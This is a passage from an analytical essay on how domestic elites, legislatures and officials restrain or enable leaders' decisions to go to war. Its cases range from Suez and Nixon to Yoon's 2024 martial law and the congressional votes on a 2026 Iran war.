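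Iraq fits the hawk's misadventure well, but the war also has a simpler explanation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many legislators and voters were afraid, and some Democrats sincerely believed that Saddam had dangerous weapons, so Bush may not have had to offer much in return for support. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues that Al Gore, the Democrat whom Bush narrowly defeated in 2000, would probably have gone to war with Iraq too, which would mean that the choice of president made little difference. Harvey is probably wrong, given how early Bush's closest advisers pressed for an invasion. In that case, Bush's preferences became policy almost unchanged under institutions that every index rated as strong.

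### How insiders shorten or prolong wars

Ronald Reagan, a hawk, sent Marines to Lebanon in 1982 as part of a peacekeeping force. Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, long supported him. The resistance came from Reagan's own side, especially Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, who with the Joint Chiefs tightly limited what the Marines could do. In October 1983 a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. Public opinion remained fairly permissive even then, according to Saunders, but Reagan's advisers convinced him that the risky mission would damage the party's reputation on security, and he withdrew the Marines early in 1984.

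Elites pushed Obama into a larger war in Afghanistan than he wanted. In 2009 he favoured a smaller commitment than his generals did, but he sent 30,000 more troops and announced at the same time when they would begin to leave. He made his senior advisers read the strategy and promise to support it. Burrows doubts that he needed to compromise, because Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats and passed his health reform without any Republican votes. Saunders answers that Obama was protecting his team, above all Robert Gates, the defence secretary he had kept on from the Bush administration. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If losing votes, a general's goodwill or one minister can each count as a reason for a leader to choose war, a researcher can nearly always find such a reason afterwards.

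Joe Biden accepted the political consequences of withdrawing completely from Afghanistan in 2021. Saunders points out that he had chosen advisers who would go along with withdrawal, and few of them blamed each other anonymously when Kabul fell. His approval rating dropped, yet Congress passed his main climate and health law a year later on a party-line vote. She suggests that polarisation may have made peace less politically damaging for Democrats, since Republicans would have opposed the law whatever he did abroad.

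### Rival accounts based on voters and parties

The best-known theory built around voters is James Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs, the domestic penalties a leader faces for making a threat and then backing down. Suppose a leader would lose 10 units by fighting and 7 by conceding, so he prefers to concede. If he has publicly threatened war and the penalty for backing down is another 4, he would now lose 11 by conceding, so he fights. The other side knows this and takes the threat more seriously. Voters can therefore push a leader towards war as well as away from it.

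The best evidence that voters punish empty threats comes from survey experiments. In 2007, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge either a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict or one who threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that this penalty shrinks when the president says that new information changed his mind or when both parties in Congress support the retreat. Insiders therefore affect how severely voters punish empty threats. Fearon's list of audiences also included rival ministers and Senate committees, so his theory does not require the audience to be the public.

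Kenneth Schultz gives the main role to the opposition party, which wants to win elections and has some access to information. It will oppose a threat it expects to be unpopular, so a bluffing government risks exposure. If the opposition supports the threat, a foreign rival can infer that the government is serious. In 1898, for example, Britain's opposition Liberals backed the government's demand that French troops leave Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and France gave way. Schultz also found that states resisted less often when a democracy started a dispute with them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that many of those disputes contained no real threat, and they found no democratic advantage in cases that did.

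William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that presidents since the Second World War launched major military operations less often when the opposing party held more seats in Congress, although small operations showed no such pattern. They also studied thousands of foreign events that might have led to American intervention, and found that presidents facing a stronger opposition were less likely to respond with force. Their samples are much larger than Saunders's handful of wars, and their findings are the strongest evidence that ordinary partisan opposition restrains presidents.

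| Account | Main constraint | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Audience costs | Voters who punish empty threats | Leaders find it hard to retreat after public threats |
| Schultz | An opposition that wants to win elections | Opposition support shows that a threat is serious |
| Howell and Pevehouse | Opponents' seats in Congress | Presidents start fewer major operations when opponents are strong |
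| Payne | The election calendar | Presidents time decisions about troops to suit elections |
| Saunders | Legislators, officers and officials | Reluctant presidents fight to keep hawks' support |

Schultz and Saunders differ most clearly over bipartisan support. Schultz treats it as evidence that a war will succeed, because an opposition party risks losing votes if it supports a failure. Saunders considers it weak evidence, because a president may have obtained it through deals or inflated estimates. The bipartisan support for war with Iraq in 2002 fits her view better. Howell and Pevehouse would expect a president to become more careful when he loses Congress, but Bush sent more troops to Iraq in 2007, just after Democrats had won both chambers. This is only a partial objection, since Congress has more influence before a war than once soldiers are fighting.

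### Why hawks may find it easier to make peace

Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 led scholars to ask why hawks can make peace with enemies when doves struggle to. The usual answer is that voters know less than leaders about whether a rival is ready to compromise. Suppose compromise is wise half the time, a dove always proposes it and a hawk proposes it only when it is wise. Voters who hear a hawk propose compromise can then be certain that it is wise, while those who hear a dove propose it still think the chance is 50 per cent.

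In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Goldfien reports that several experiments and historical studies support hawks' advantage in making peace, but argues that this advantage depends on elections. A dictator does not need the public's trust, and the insiders who can punish him usually know the international situation as well as he does. Doves, who want agreement more, should therefore be better placed to make peace in autocracies. Goldfien's examples are the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, in which the elected hawks Reagan and Menachem Begin reached agreements with the unelected doves Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat. These two successes show how such a pairing can work, but they are not evidence of how often it does.

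Saunders thinks elites give hawkish leaders more freedom than dovish ones to make both war and peace, because a dove has to concede more to win hawks' support than a hawk does to win doves'. If elites didn't have this effect, and elections gave doves as much of an advantage in making war as hawks have in making peace, policy would move towards the middle under both kinds of leader. Reagan could send Marines to Beirut and later sign arms treaties with Moscow, so his reputation as a hawk would have been a poor guide to how much risk he would accept on a given decision.

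### Less difference between leaders, but more risk

Saunders's argument changes what it means for institutions to weaken the effect of a leader's traits. An invented example uses the earlier formula R = kT, where k is the share of a leader's departure from the average that reaches policy. A hawk wants 1.5 units more risk than an average leader, and a dove wants 1.5 units less. In one country, insiders restrain both equally, with a k of 0.6. In another, they restrain the dove more than the hawk, with a k of 0.4 for the dove and 0.8 for the hawk.

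| | Leader's preference | Equal restraint | Unequal restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Dove | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Gap between them | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average risk | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

A researcher who compared leaders would find their influence reduced equally in both countries. But the second country takes more risk on average, although its insiders are no more hawkish than its leaders. Saunders cites several studies that found that the two American parties differ little in their use of force, despite their different preferences. This could mean that institutions restrain hawks, push doves into wars, or both.

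The insiders may also prefer more risk than the leader does. If E is the risk they want, a constrained leader's policy is

R = kT + (1 − k)E

With k at 0.4 and E at 2, the dove who wanted −1.5 ends up at +0.6. A stronger constraint (a smaller k) would raise the risk further. Burrows thinks a president facing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could be in this position, because both parties in Congress compete to look tough on China. In his view, the old division between Republican hawks and Democratic doves no longer applies to China. It has also weakened over Ukraine, where many Republicans opposed aid that a Democratic president wanted. Insiders can exert this pressure only while a president needs their support, and Hyde and Saunders have since argued that American presidents increasingly don't need it.

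It is hard to establish whether insiders want more risk than voters. At the book's launch, the defence scholar Kori Schake objected that the public often demands aggressive policies, and that force is sometimes the best choice. Saunders agreed that presidents sometimes have to resist a hawkish public. She compares insiders' preferences with what attentive, fully informed voters would choose, which nobody can observe.

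The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both challenges her theory and illustrates the danger. Several of John F. Kennedy's generals and former secretary of state Dean Acheson urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites. Kennedy, a Democrat with a domestic programme to protect, chose a naval blockade instead. He informed congressional leaders only after he had decided, and he kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. His advisers were divided, so he did not have to defy all of them. But if the advocates of an air strike had been able to overrule him, as Syria's leadership overruled Hafiz al-Asad in 1970, the United States would probably have attacked Soviet forces in Cuba.

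## When democratic checks stop a leader's gamble and when they fail

Kennedy decided to blockade Cuba before telling congressional leaders, as American law allowed. In *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, Hyde and Saunders treat this latitude as a normal part of government. A regime's institutions set a default level of constraint, which is usually higher in democracies. Leaders also have "agency space", which is some room to move above or below that level. A democratic leader can escape some constraint by acting secretly, acting before anyone can respond, or relying on loyal supporters to forgive a failure. A dictator can take on more constraint, for example by letting nationalist protests grow until backing down would be dangerous.

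Suppose, using invented numbers, that constraint runs from 0 to 10. A democracy has a default of 7 and its leaders can move between 5 and 9, while an autocracy has a default of 3 and its leaders can move between 1 and 5. A prime minister who plans a war in secret and a dictator who has encouraged protests may both be at 5, and they may behave alike. But the prime minister is at the lower limit of his range and risks a scandal if the secret comes out, while the dictator is at the upper limit of his and risks a revolution. Hyde and Saunders use this difference in risk to explain why dictators seldom constrain themselves, even though this would make their threats and promises more credible.

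### Has the American president's agency space grown?

Hyde and Saunders (2025) argue in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order* that leaders of many democracies, especially American presidents, can now escape constraints much more easily than before. They conclude that the United States is arguably still a democracy but now has, in effect, the foreign policy of a personalist regime.

Some researchers blame three trends for weakening the checks on American presidents. A few television channels once reached most Americans, so a president had to assume voters would hear about his failures. He can now send separate messages to separate audiences, and many people avoid the news altogether. Extreme polarisation means his party's voters stay loyal whatever he does, which leaves its legislators little reason to investigate him. And after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave presidents wide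 powers to use force and conduct surveillance, which neither Congress nor the courts were eager to take back. Barack Obama, who had campaigned against the Iraq war, used the same powers for drone strikes.

These trends developed over decades, so they explain a slow decline better than a sudden break. Hyde and Saunders see a break in 2025, which they attribute to Donald Trump's own attacks on the remaining constraints and his replacement of independent advisers with loyalists.

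Their argument also depends on how strong the old checks were. Harry Truman went to war in Korea without asking Congress to authorise it. In 1999 Bill Clinton kept bombing Serbia after the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on whether to support the campaign, and in 2011 Obama kept bombing Libya past the legal time limit for unauthorised hostilities. Courts still restrain Trump on tariffs and some domestic matters. A narrower question is whether a president can now gamble with war as a personalist ruler can. Comparing recent American cases with three from other countries or earlier years helps answer it.

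### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wanted to remove him from power. In October, British, French and Israeli officials met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt. Britain and France would then invade, claiming that they wanted to separate the two sides.

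A few senior ministers knew about the agreement. The full cabinet approved intervening if Israel attacked, but Eden did not tell most of its members that Britain had helped arrange the attack. He also kept the plan from parliament and the United States. Parliament could have brought down his government, but his party had a majority and stood by him. On 1 November, with British bombers already over Egypt, the Commons rejected a motion of censure by 324 votes to 255.

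The effective check came from Washington. Investors were selling pounds, and the Eisenhower administration would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain stopped fighting. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, had been one of the keenest supporters of the invasion, but now told the cabinet that Britain could not afford to continue. The fighting ended at midnight on 6 November, less than two days after the first paratroops had landed. Eden resigned in January 1957, citing his health, after falsely telling the Commons that he had not known Israel would attack.

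### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama had warned a year earlier that using such weapons would cross a red line, and he and the British prime minister, David Cameron, openly prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. Cameron recalled parliament, and on 29 August the Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. Thirty Conservatives and nine of their Liberal Democrat coalition partners voted against the government.

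Cameron did not legally need Parliament's approval to strike Syria in 2013, but when the Commons voted against it, he said at once that he would respect the result. Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress for authority to strike, though he claimed he could act without it. A Senate committee voted 10 to 7 in favor, but the House seemed likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama asked Congress to postpone the vote, so nobody knows whether he would have obeyed a refusal.

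Neither leader suffered severe consequences. Cameron won a majority at the next election, and Obama faced lasting criticism for not enforcing his warning. Later events suggest that the check depended on their willingness to ask legislators for approval, since the law in both countries was unchanged when their successors acted without asking first. After another chemical attack in 2017, Trump fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base without consulting Congress. In 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria and let parliament debate them afterwards.

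### South Korea, 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol took two gambles in late 2024, and his opponents could stop only one of them. In October, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop leaflets. According to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026), a Seoul court later found that Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had hoped to provoke an armed attack that would justify martial law.

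Legislators could not object to an operation that the government would neither confirm nor deny. The court also found that the head of military counterintelligence had helped to hide it (Yeo, 2026, *Yoon convicted in North Korea drone case*). The two Koreas avoided fighting only because the North chose not to retaliate.

Yoon declared martial law anyway, late on 3 December. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that he told six ministers of his plan, called in six more to make up a quorum and began the meeting when four of those had arrived. He never told the other seven. The Constitutional Court's judgment, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), found that the ministers present had no chance to give their opinions. Yoon went ahead without their required signatures.

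He had more trouble with the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a majority of its members can demand an end to martial law, and opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats. Police blocked the gates, soldiers arrived by helicopter, and Yoon ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members could gather. Some members climbed over the walls. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 who got in voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it roughly six hours after it began.

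The Constitutional Court credited this result to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. The Assembly's legal power might have been worthless if the troops had acted more energetically. Korean institutions gave Assembly members a lawful way to stop Yoon, but the members also needed help from people he commanded.

Removing Yoon from office took longer. The first impeachment attempt failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. The second passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and at least 12 members of his party must have supported it. The Constitutional Court removed him 111 days later, on 4 April 2025 (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). Removal required six votes, and all eight sitting justices voted for it.

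In February 2026 a district court sentenced former President Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports that the judges said sending troops to the Assembly was the core of the case. An appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

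Higher courts have condemned Yoon's conduct but narrowed the legal scope of some of the crimes. In November 2026, the Supreme Court called the martial law declaration unconstitutional in the former prime minister's case. But according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*, the court also required courts to establish each defendant's intent before convicting them of insurrection.

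On 4 December an appeals court cut former President Yoon's sentence for the drone flights into North Korea from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the court's view that a person benefits the enemy only if he actually damages the country's military interests. The judges still found that Yoon had approved the flights to create conditions for martial law. His lawyers had argued that nobody briefed him and that the flights were a response to the North's rubbish-filled balloons.

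### The United States, 2025–26

In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed at least 67 people by 6 November, when the Senate voted 51 to 49 to reject a measure to block them or an attack on Venezuela (Common Dreams, *Senate GOP Kills Bill That Would Block Trump Boat Bombings*, 2025). An earlier attempt to limit the strikes had failed 48 to 51. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that surprised Congress (CBS News, *House votes down latest war powers resolution to block Trump*). A House resolution to withdraw from Venezuela then failed on a tied vote.

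The largest gamble was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and to end them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised them, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. The law also says that Congress can order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and no presidential signature, but administrations of both parties have called that provision unconstitutional. A joint resolution has clear legal force but can be vetoed, and PolitiFact notes that no war-powers resolution has ever overcome a veto.

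Congress had voted on the Iran war 21 times by 19 November, according to *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026). At first hardly anyone crossed party lines. JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026) reports that one Republican senator, Rand Paul, voted to limit the war and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted against limiting it. Some members had legal reasons for refusing to limit the war. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, held that only ground troops required Congress's approval (quoted in Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). By April the House was almost evenly split, as NTD's *House Votes Down Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) shows.

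In June both chambers passed a concurrent resolution ordering a withdrawal from the Iran war. Four Republican senators supported it. Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* lists two other Republicans who missed the vote. If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie. Trump berated Republican senators at a lunch the next day, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. The Senate then rejected a separate joint resolution (ARLnow, *U.S. Senate · S.J.Res. 185*). The House rebuked Trump again in July, as Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026) reports, and once more in September.

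| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For limiting or ending the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47 | 53 | Rejected |
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 | Rejected |
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 | Rejected |
| Early June | House | 215 | 208 | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Passed |
| 24 June | Senate | 47 | 50 | Rejected |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | Rejected |
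| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 | Passed |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Rejected |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Rejected |

The administration ignored the June resolution, saying it was not binding. Demand Progress, a campaign group, replies that the 1973 law gives this kind of resolution a special role, and Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that such resolutions can have legal effects even without the force of law. The administration's argument is serious because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties without presenting a bill to the president. If that argument prevails, Congress can order a withdrawal only through a measure that the president can veto.

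Voters punished Trump's party in the midterm elections of 3 November, but Trump cannot stand for president again. Two weeks later, only 31 per cent of Americans approved of the war. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. If every member votes, Democrats will still be 11 senators and 32 representatives short of overriding a veto.

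The budget will give the new majority a stronger check on the war. A president can veto a law that forbids spending on a war, but not Congress's refusal to provide new money. The war had cost over $47 billion by late October. Refusing money is politically dangerous because opponents will accuse Congress of abandoning soldiers in the field. The Pentagon may also be able to keep fighting for a while with money it already has.

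Hyde and Saunders published their argument before the Iran war began, so the war is a better test of the argument than the events that inspired it. Senate votes on the war support their point about partisan loyalty. In February 2020, eight Republican senators voted to limit Trump's power to attack Iran. In the 2026 votes, no more than four did, although this time the country was fighting a long and unpopular war.

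Fear of losing an election cannot be the only reason senators opposed resolutions to block Trump's war in Iran. Murray notes in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Bill Cassidy supported the June resolution shortly after losing his primary, but opposed similar ones in September and November, when he no longer had a seat to protect. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, voted yes in September but no in November. He told CBS News that the resolution was only a statement and he had already made it (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

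The election result fits the label of personalist rule less well, because voters gave control of Congress to the president's opponents, who may now withhold money from him. The evidence so far supports Hyde and Saunders on a president's freedom to start a war, but it doesn't yet show whether he can keep fighting one when Congress opposes him.

### Stopping the act and punishing the leader

Yoon's drone flights and his martial law belong in separate rows, because the same leader faced very different checks on them.

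| Gamble | Who knew beforehand | Who could block it | How fast a check worked | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez | A few ministers; the cabinet knew part of the plan | Cabinet and parliament; in practice, the United States | Within a week of the first British bombing | Resignation two months later |
| Syria, 2013 | Everyone | The Commons and Congress, once the leaders asked them | Before any strike | Criticism |
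| Drone flights | The defence minister and some officers | Nobody outside the chain of command | Never | 23-year sentence on appeal |
| Martial law | About ten ministers, shortly before, and some commanders | A majority of the Assembly; soldiers and police | Six hours | Removal in four months; life sentence, under appeal |
| Iran war | Senior officials and Israel; Congress had not voted | Two-thirds of Congress, or a majority that withholds money | No check had ended it by November 2026 | His party's defeat in the midterms |

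The threat of punishment can deter a leader from gambling only if he expects to be punished and still has something to lose. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke explained how the threat of removal can instead encourage a gamble. Voters do not know what the leader knew, so they judge him by results. If his war is going badly, he expects to lose office when he ends it. If he fights on, he might still win and stay in office, and voters cannot punish him further for a heavier defeat, so the country bears the additional risk.

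A simple model makes this clearer. Let q be the leader's chance of keeping office if he is cautious and w his chance if he gambles. Office is worth S to him, losing it costs him D (in exile or prison, for example), and a failed gamble brings an extra penalty, P. He gambles if

wS − (1 − w)(D + P) > qS − (1 − q)D

which simplifies to

w − q > (1 − w)P / (S + D)

With no extra penalty, he gambles whenever doing so improves his chance of survival, even from 1 per cent to 2. With a penalty, his choice also depends on D. Suppose S and P are both 10, and his chance of keeping office is 10 per cent if he is cautious and 30 per cent if he gambles. The left side is then 0.2. If he can retire safely (D = 0), the right side is 0.7 and he stays cautious. If losing office means prison whatever he does (D = 30), the right side falls to 0.175 and he gambles. Severe punishment for losing office therefore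 encourages him to gamble, whereas severe punishment for the gamble itself deters him.

Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), applied similar reasoning to the First World War. Germany's rulers were too repressive to expect a safe retirement but not repressive enough to suppress their opponents after a defeat. A modest loss therefore threatened them almost as much as a disaster. As their prospects worsened, they took greater risks, such as unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. Democratic leaders could expect to lose office after a defeat but seldom lost their freedom, while a fully repressive dictator could hope to survive a modest defeat.

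This can be true even though Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans had earlier found that insecure leaders start fewer crises. A crisis usually worsens an insecure leader's chances of staying in office, so he avoids it. He gambles for survival when those chances are already so low that almost any upheaval would improve them.

Yoon fits the model only in part. South Korean courts had imprisoned four former presidents, so he had reason to fear life after office. But the opposition was eight votes short of the two-thirds it needed to impeach him, and his removal did not look imminent until he declared martial law. He may have overestimated his chance of success. Trump's position is different because removing him takes two-thirds of the Senate, and the constitution already bars him from another term, so voters cannot punish him by denying him one. Under the model, he has no special reason to gamble for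 survival, but voters can also do little to deter him.

### What the successful checks had in common

Checks worked when people outside the leader's circle learned of the gamble in time and could stop it by refusing something. British legislators withheld their approval from Cameron, the United States refused to support a loan to Britain, and Korean soldiers and police withheld their full effort. The Korean Assembly had to act, but it needed only a simple majority. Congress faced a much harder task over Iran, because the war would continue unless Congress acted, and opponents needed enough votes to override a presidential veto.

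Checks were also more likely to work when the people who could refuse did not depend on the leader. Eisenhower owed Eden nothing, and Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly. Party loyalty protected Eden in the Commons and Trump in the Senate. But 30 of Cameron's own Conservatives defied him, so legislators do not always vote with their party's leader.

These cases come from only three countries, too few to test the conditions separately, and Britain and the United States each appear more than once. Early knowledge, a low voting threshold and independent opponents often occurred together, and the leaders also differed. Cameron and Obama invited their legislatures to decide, which a more reckless leader might not have done, so the Syrian case is weak evidence of whether the same legislatures could have stopped a leader determined to attack.

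The known cases are also a biased sample. They leave out plans that leaders dropped because they expected resistance, so checks will look weaker than they are. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because gambles that escaped checks can stay hidden. Investigators established Yoon's part in the drone flights after he had lost power, and they might never have been able to if his martial law had succeeded.

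## Senior officials who restrain a head of government

Ministers, generals and advisers usually hear of a gamble before legislators do, because the leader needs them to plan it and carry it out. But the leader can normally dismiss them and seldom needs their formal consent. They can restrain him only if he values their judgement, cannot quickly replace them, or fears what they might tell others.

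### What officials can do with an order they think reckless

| Method | What makes it work | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Argue | The leader is undecided and trusts the official's expertise | He plans with other people |
| Ask for the order in writing | He fears blame if it goes wrong | He signs it |
| Delay | He may calm down or lose interest | He persists, sets a short deadline or calls a subordinate directly |
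| Seek a legal opinion | The law is clear and subordinates fear prosecution | He finds a lawyer who approves |
| Inform others | A legislature, court or ally can act on the news | Secrecy laws, or a party that stays loyal |
| Resign or refuse | Several people go together and are hard to replace | A willing successor |

In Britain, a senior civil servant who considers a spending decision improper can ask the minister for a written direction. The minister can still order the spending, but auditors receive a copy of the direction and the minister cannot later blame officials for the decision.

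In October 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert to try to convince the Soviet Union that he might do something extreme over Vietnam. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping Nixon would forget, but Nixon persisted. According to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016), a B-52 carrying thermonuclear bombs came dangerously close to an accident during the operation.

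Resignations are more effective when officials coordinate them. In October 1973 Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. His deputy also refused, but the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. In January 2021 Donald Trump considered appointing an acting attorney general who would support his claims of election fraud. The Justice Department's leaders told him they would resign together, and he dropped the plan.

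### Schlesinger and Nixon's last weeks

The best-known story of officials restraining a president is poorly documented. In the summer of 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out certain orders from Nixon. The Washington Post published a version of the story on 22 August, two weeks after Nixon resigned. According to the online journal Pearls and Irritations, the historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked it himself.

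In some accounts officers had to consult Schlesinger, and in others either Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Later accounts emphasise nuclear weapons, but a New York Times report of 25 August, quoted by TIME, was about orders to military units that might block "the constitutional process". In that report Schlesinger said he had been careful not to interfere with the proper chain of command. Blaine Taylor recounts that Schlesinger later described a July meeting at which he gave General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, instructions about orders.

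The historian Stanley Kutler rejected the story in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no supporting documents and no other official who confirmed it. The messages that Brown and Schlesinger sent to commanders that week were routine, though some officers Kutler interviewed years later resented even those. Their resentment is limited evidence because it concerned the written messages, and Schlesinger could have instructed Brown orally.

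Even the Pentagon's historians disagree about the story. Poole (2015), in *The Decline of Détente*, attributes it to press reports and adds that President Gerald Ford had been assured that Schlesinger took no such measures. *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, from the Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office, treats the scheme as fact and says Ford was angry because Schlesinger chose to tell reporters about it.

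The absence of documents proves little, since an official who planned to intercept a president's orders would be unwise to write that down. Schlesinger probably said something to Brown. But the chain of command already ran through the defence secretary, so an instruction to send him every order could have been a reminder of the rules or part of a plan to disobey Nixon. Nixon gave no dangerous order, so nobody knows whether the officers would have followed him or Schlesinger.

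### Israel's security chiefs and Iran

The evidence is better for a dispute in Israel in 2010, because people on both sides agree that it took place. In November 2012 the television programme Uvda reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Ehud Barak had ordered the armed forces into "P Plus", a state of readiness for war with Iran. They gave the order at the end of a meeting of senior ministers, as two of the security chiefs were about to leave the room.

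According to *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint*, a study of the dispute, Meir Dagan, the head of the foreign intelligence agency Mossad, told the two politicians that only the cabinet could lawfully decide to go to war. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, warned that Israel's enemies would notice the preparations and might respond in a way that led to war (Maclean's, *Israeli PM was ready to attack Iran nuclear program*). In Ynet's *Was Israel on verge of war in 2010?*, he adds that an order to prepare makes sense only if the government is sure it wants to follow through.

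In The Forward's *Israeli Army Resisted March to Iran War*, Barak recalls Ashkenazi raising a different objection, that the army could not carry out a successful strike. Barak also denies that the alert necessarily meant an attack, or that a chief of staff could veto one. If he is right, the chiefs were reporting a practical limit more than restraining a risk-taker. But a leader can rarely check such a report, so a general who opposes a war has a reason to give a pessimistic account of his army's readiness. Israel National News notes that neither Dagan nor Ashkenazi refused an order.

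Dagan continued his campaign after he left office in January 2011. He criticised Netanyahu's policy to journalists on his last day, called a strike on Iran "stupid" that May and argued his case on American television in 2012. Barak later conceded that the public campaign had hardened opposition in Washington. Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, called Dagan's statements unethical and thought he should have resigned if he felt so strongly. Yadlin also thought Dagan had given Iran free access to Israel's internal debate.

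Besides the chiefs, two ministers were an obstacle to a strike. Barak said in 2015 that Yuval Steinitz and Moshe Ya'alon had prevented one in 2011, the year Dagan, Ashkenazi and the head of internal security all left their posts.

### Milley's calls and an order that officials reversed

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) reports that the book *Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, called the conversations secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China of an attack. In *Statement of General Mark A. Milley, USA* (2021), Milley told the Senate that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had directed the first call and that China had requested the second. Eight people sat in on one call and 11 on the other.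 Milley said he made the calls because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and he was certain that Trump did not intend one. By this account, he was conveying the president's intentions rather than obstructing them. The historian Richard Kohn told PolitiFact that such calls in themselves fall within established practice.

The dispute about nuclear orders is harder to settle. On 8 January, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, asked Milley whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley then met with senior officers. According to Woodward and Costa, as reported by The Japan Times (2021), he told them to consult him before acting on any launch order and considered their agreement an oath. Milley testified that he only refreshed their knowledge of the procedures, and a statement from the Joint Chiefs of Staff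 (2021) gives the same purpose. Both accounts could describe the same words. The chairman has no operational control over a launch, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) stresses, but Milley said that presidential directives put him in the "chain of communication" so that he can advise. An officer who insists on being consulted is following procedure, unless he intends to use the consultation to stop the order.

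Milley's testimony contains a clearer case of restraint that received much less attention. On 9 November 2020 Esper recommended keeping troops in Afghanistan until conditions improved, and Trump dismissed him the same day. Two days later Milley received a signed order to withdraw all troops by 15 January. Two aides had drafted it outside the normal process, according to evidence given to the House committee on the Capitol attack. After officials discussed the risks with the White House, the administration rescinded the order. On 17 November it told the military to keep 2,500 troops in Afghanistan.

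Milley was defending his own conduct, but he offered the Senate his records and witnesses, and others could check the dates of the orders. The officials used only argument, which worked because the deadline was two months away and the military had to carry out the withdrawal. They kept the United States in a war that the elected president wanted to leave, so people who think the withdrawal was the less risky choice would count this as a failure of civilian control.

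### Who can refuse a nuclear launch?

American officials have the least room to restrain a president over a nuclear launch. Only the president can order one, and he need not consult anyone. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. The tradition began partly as a way to control the military. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff had approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, and Harry Truman took control of further use afterwards.

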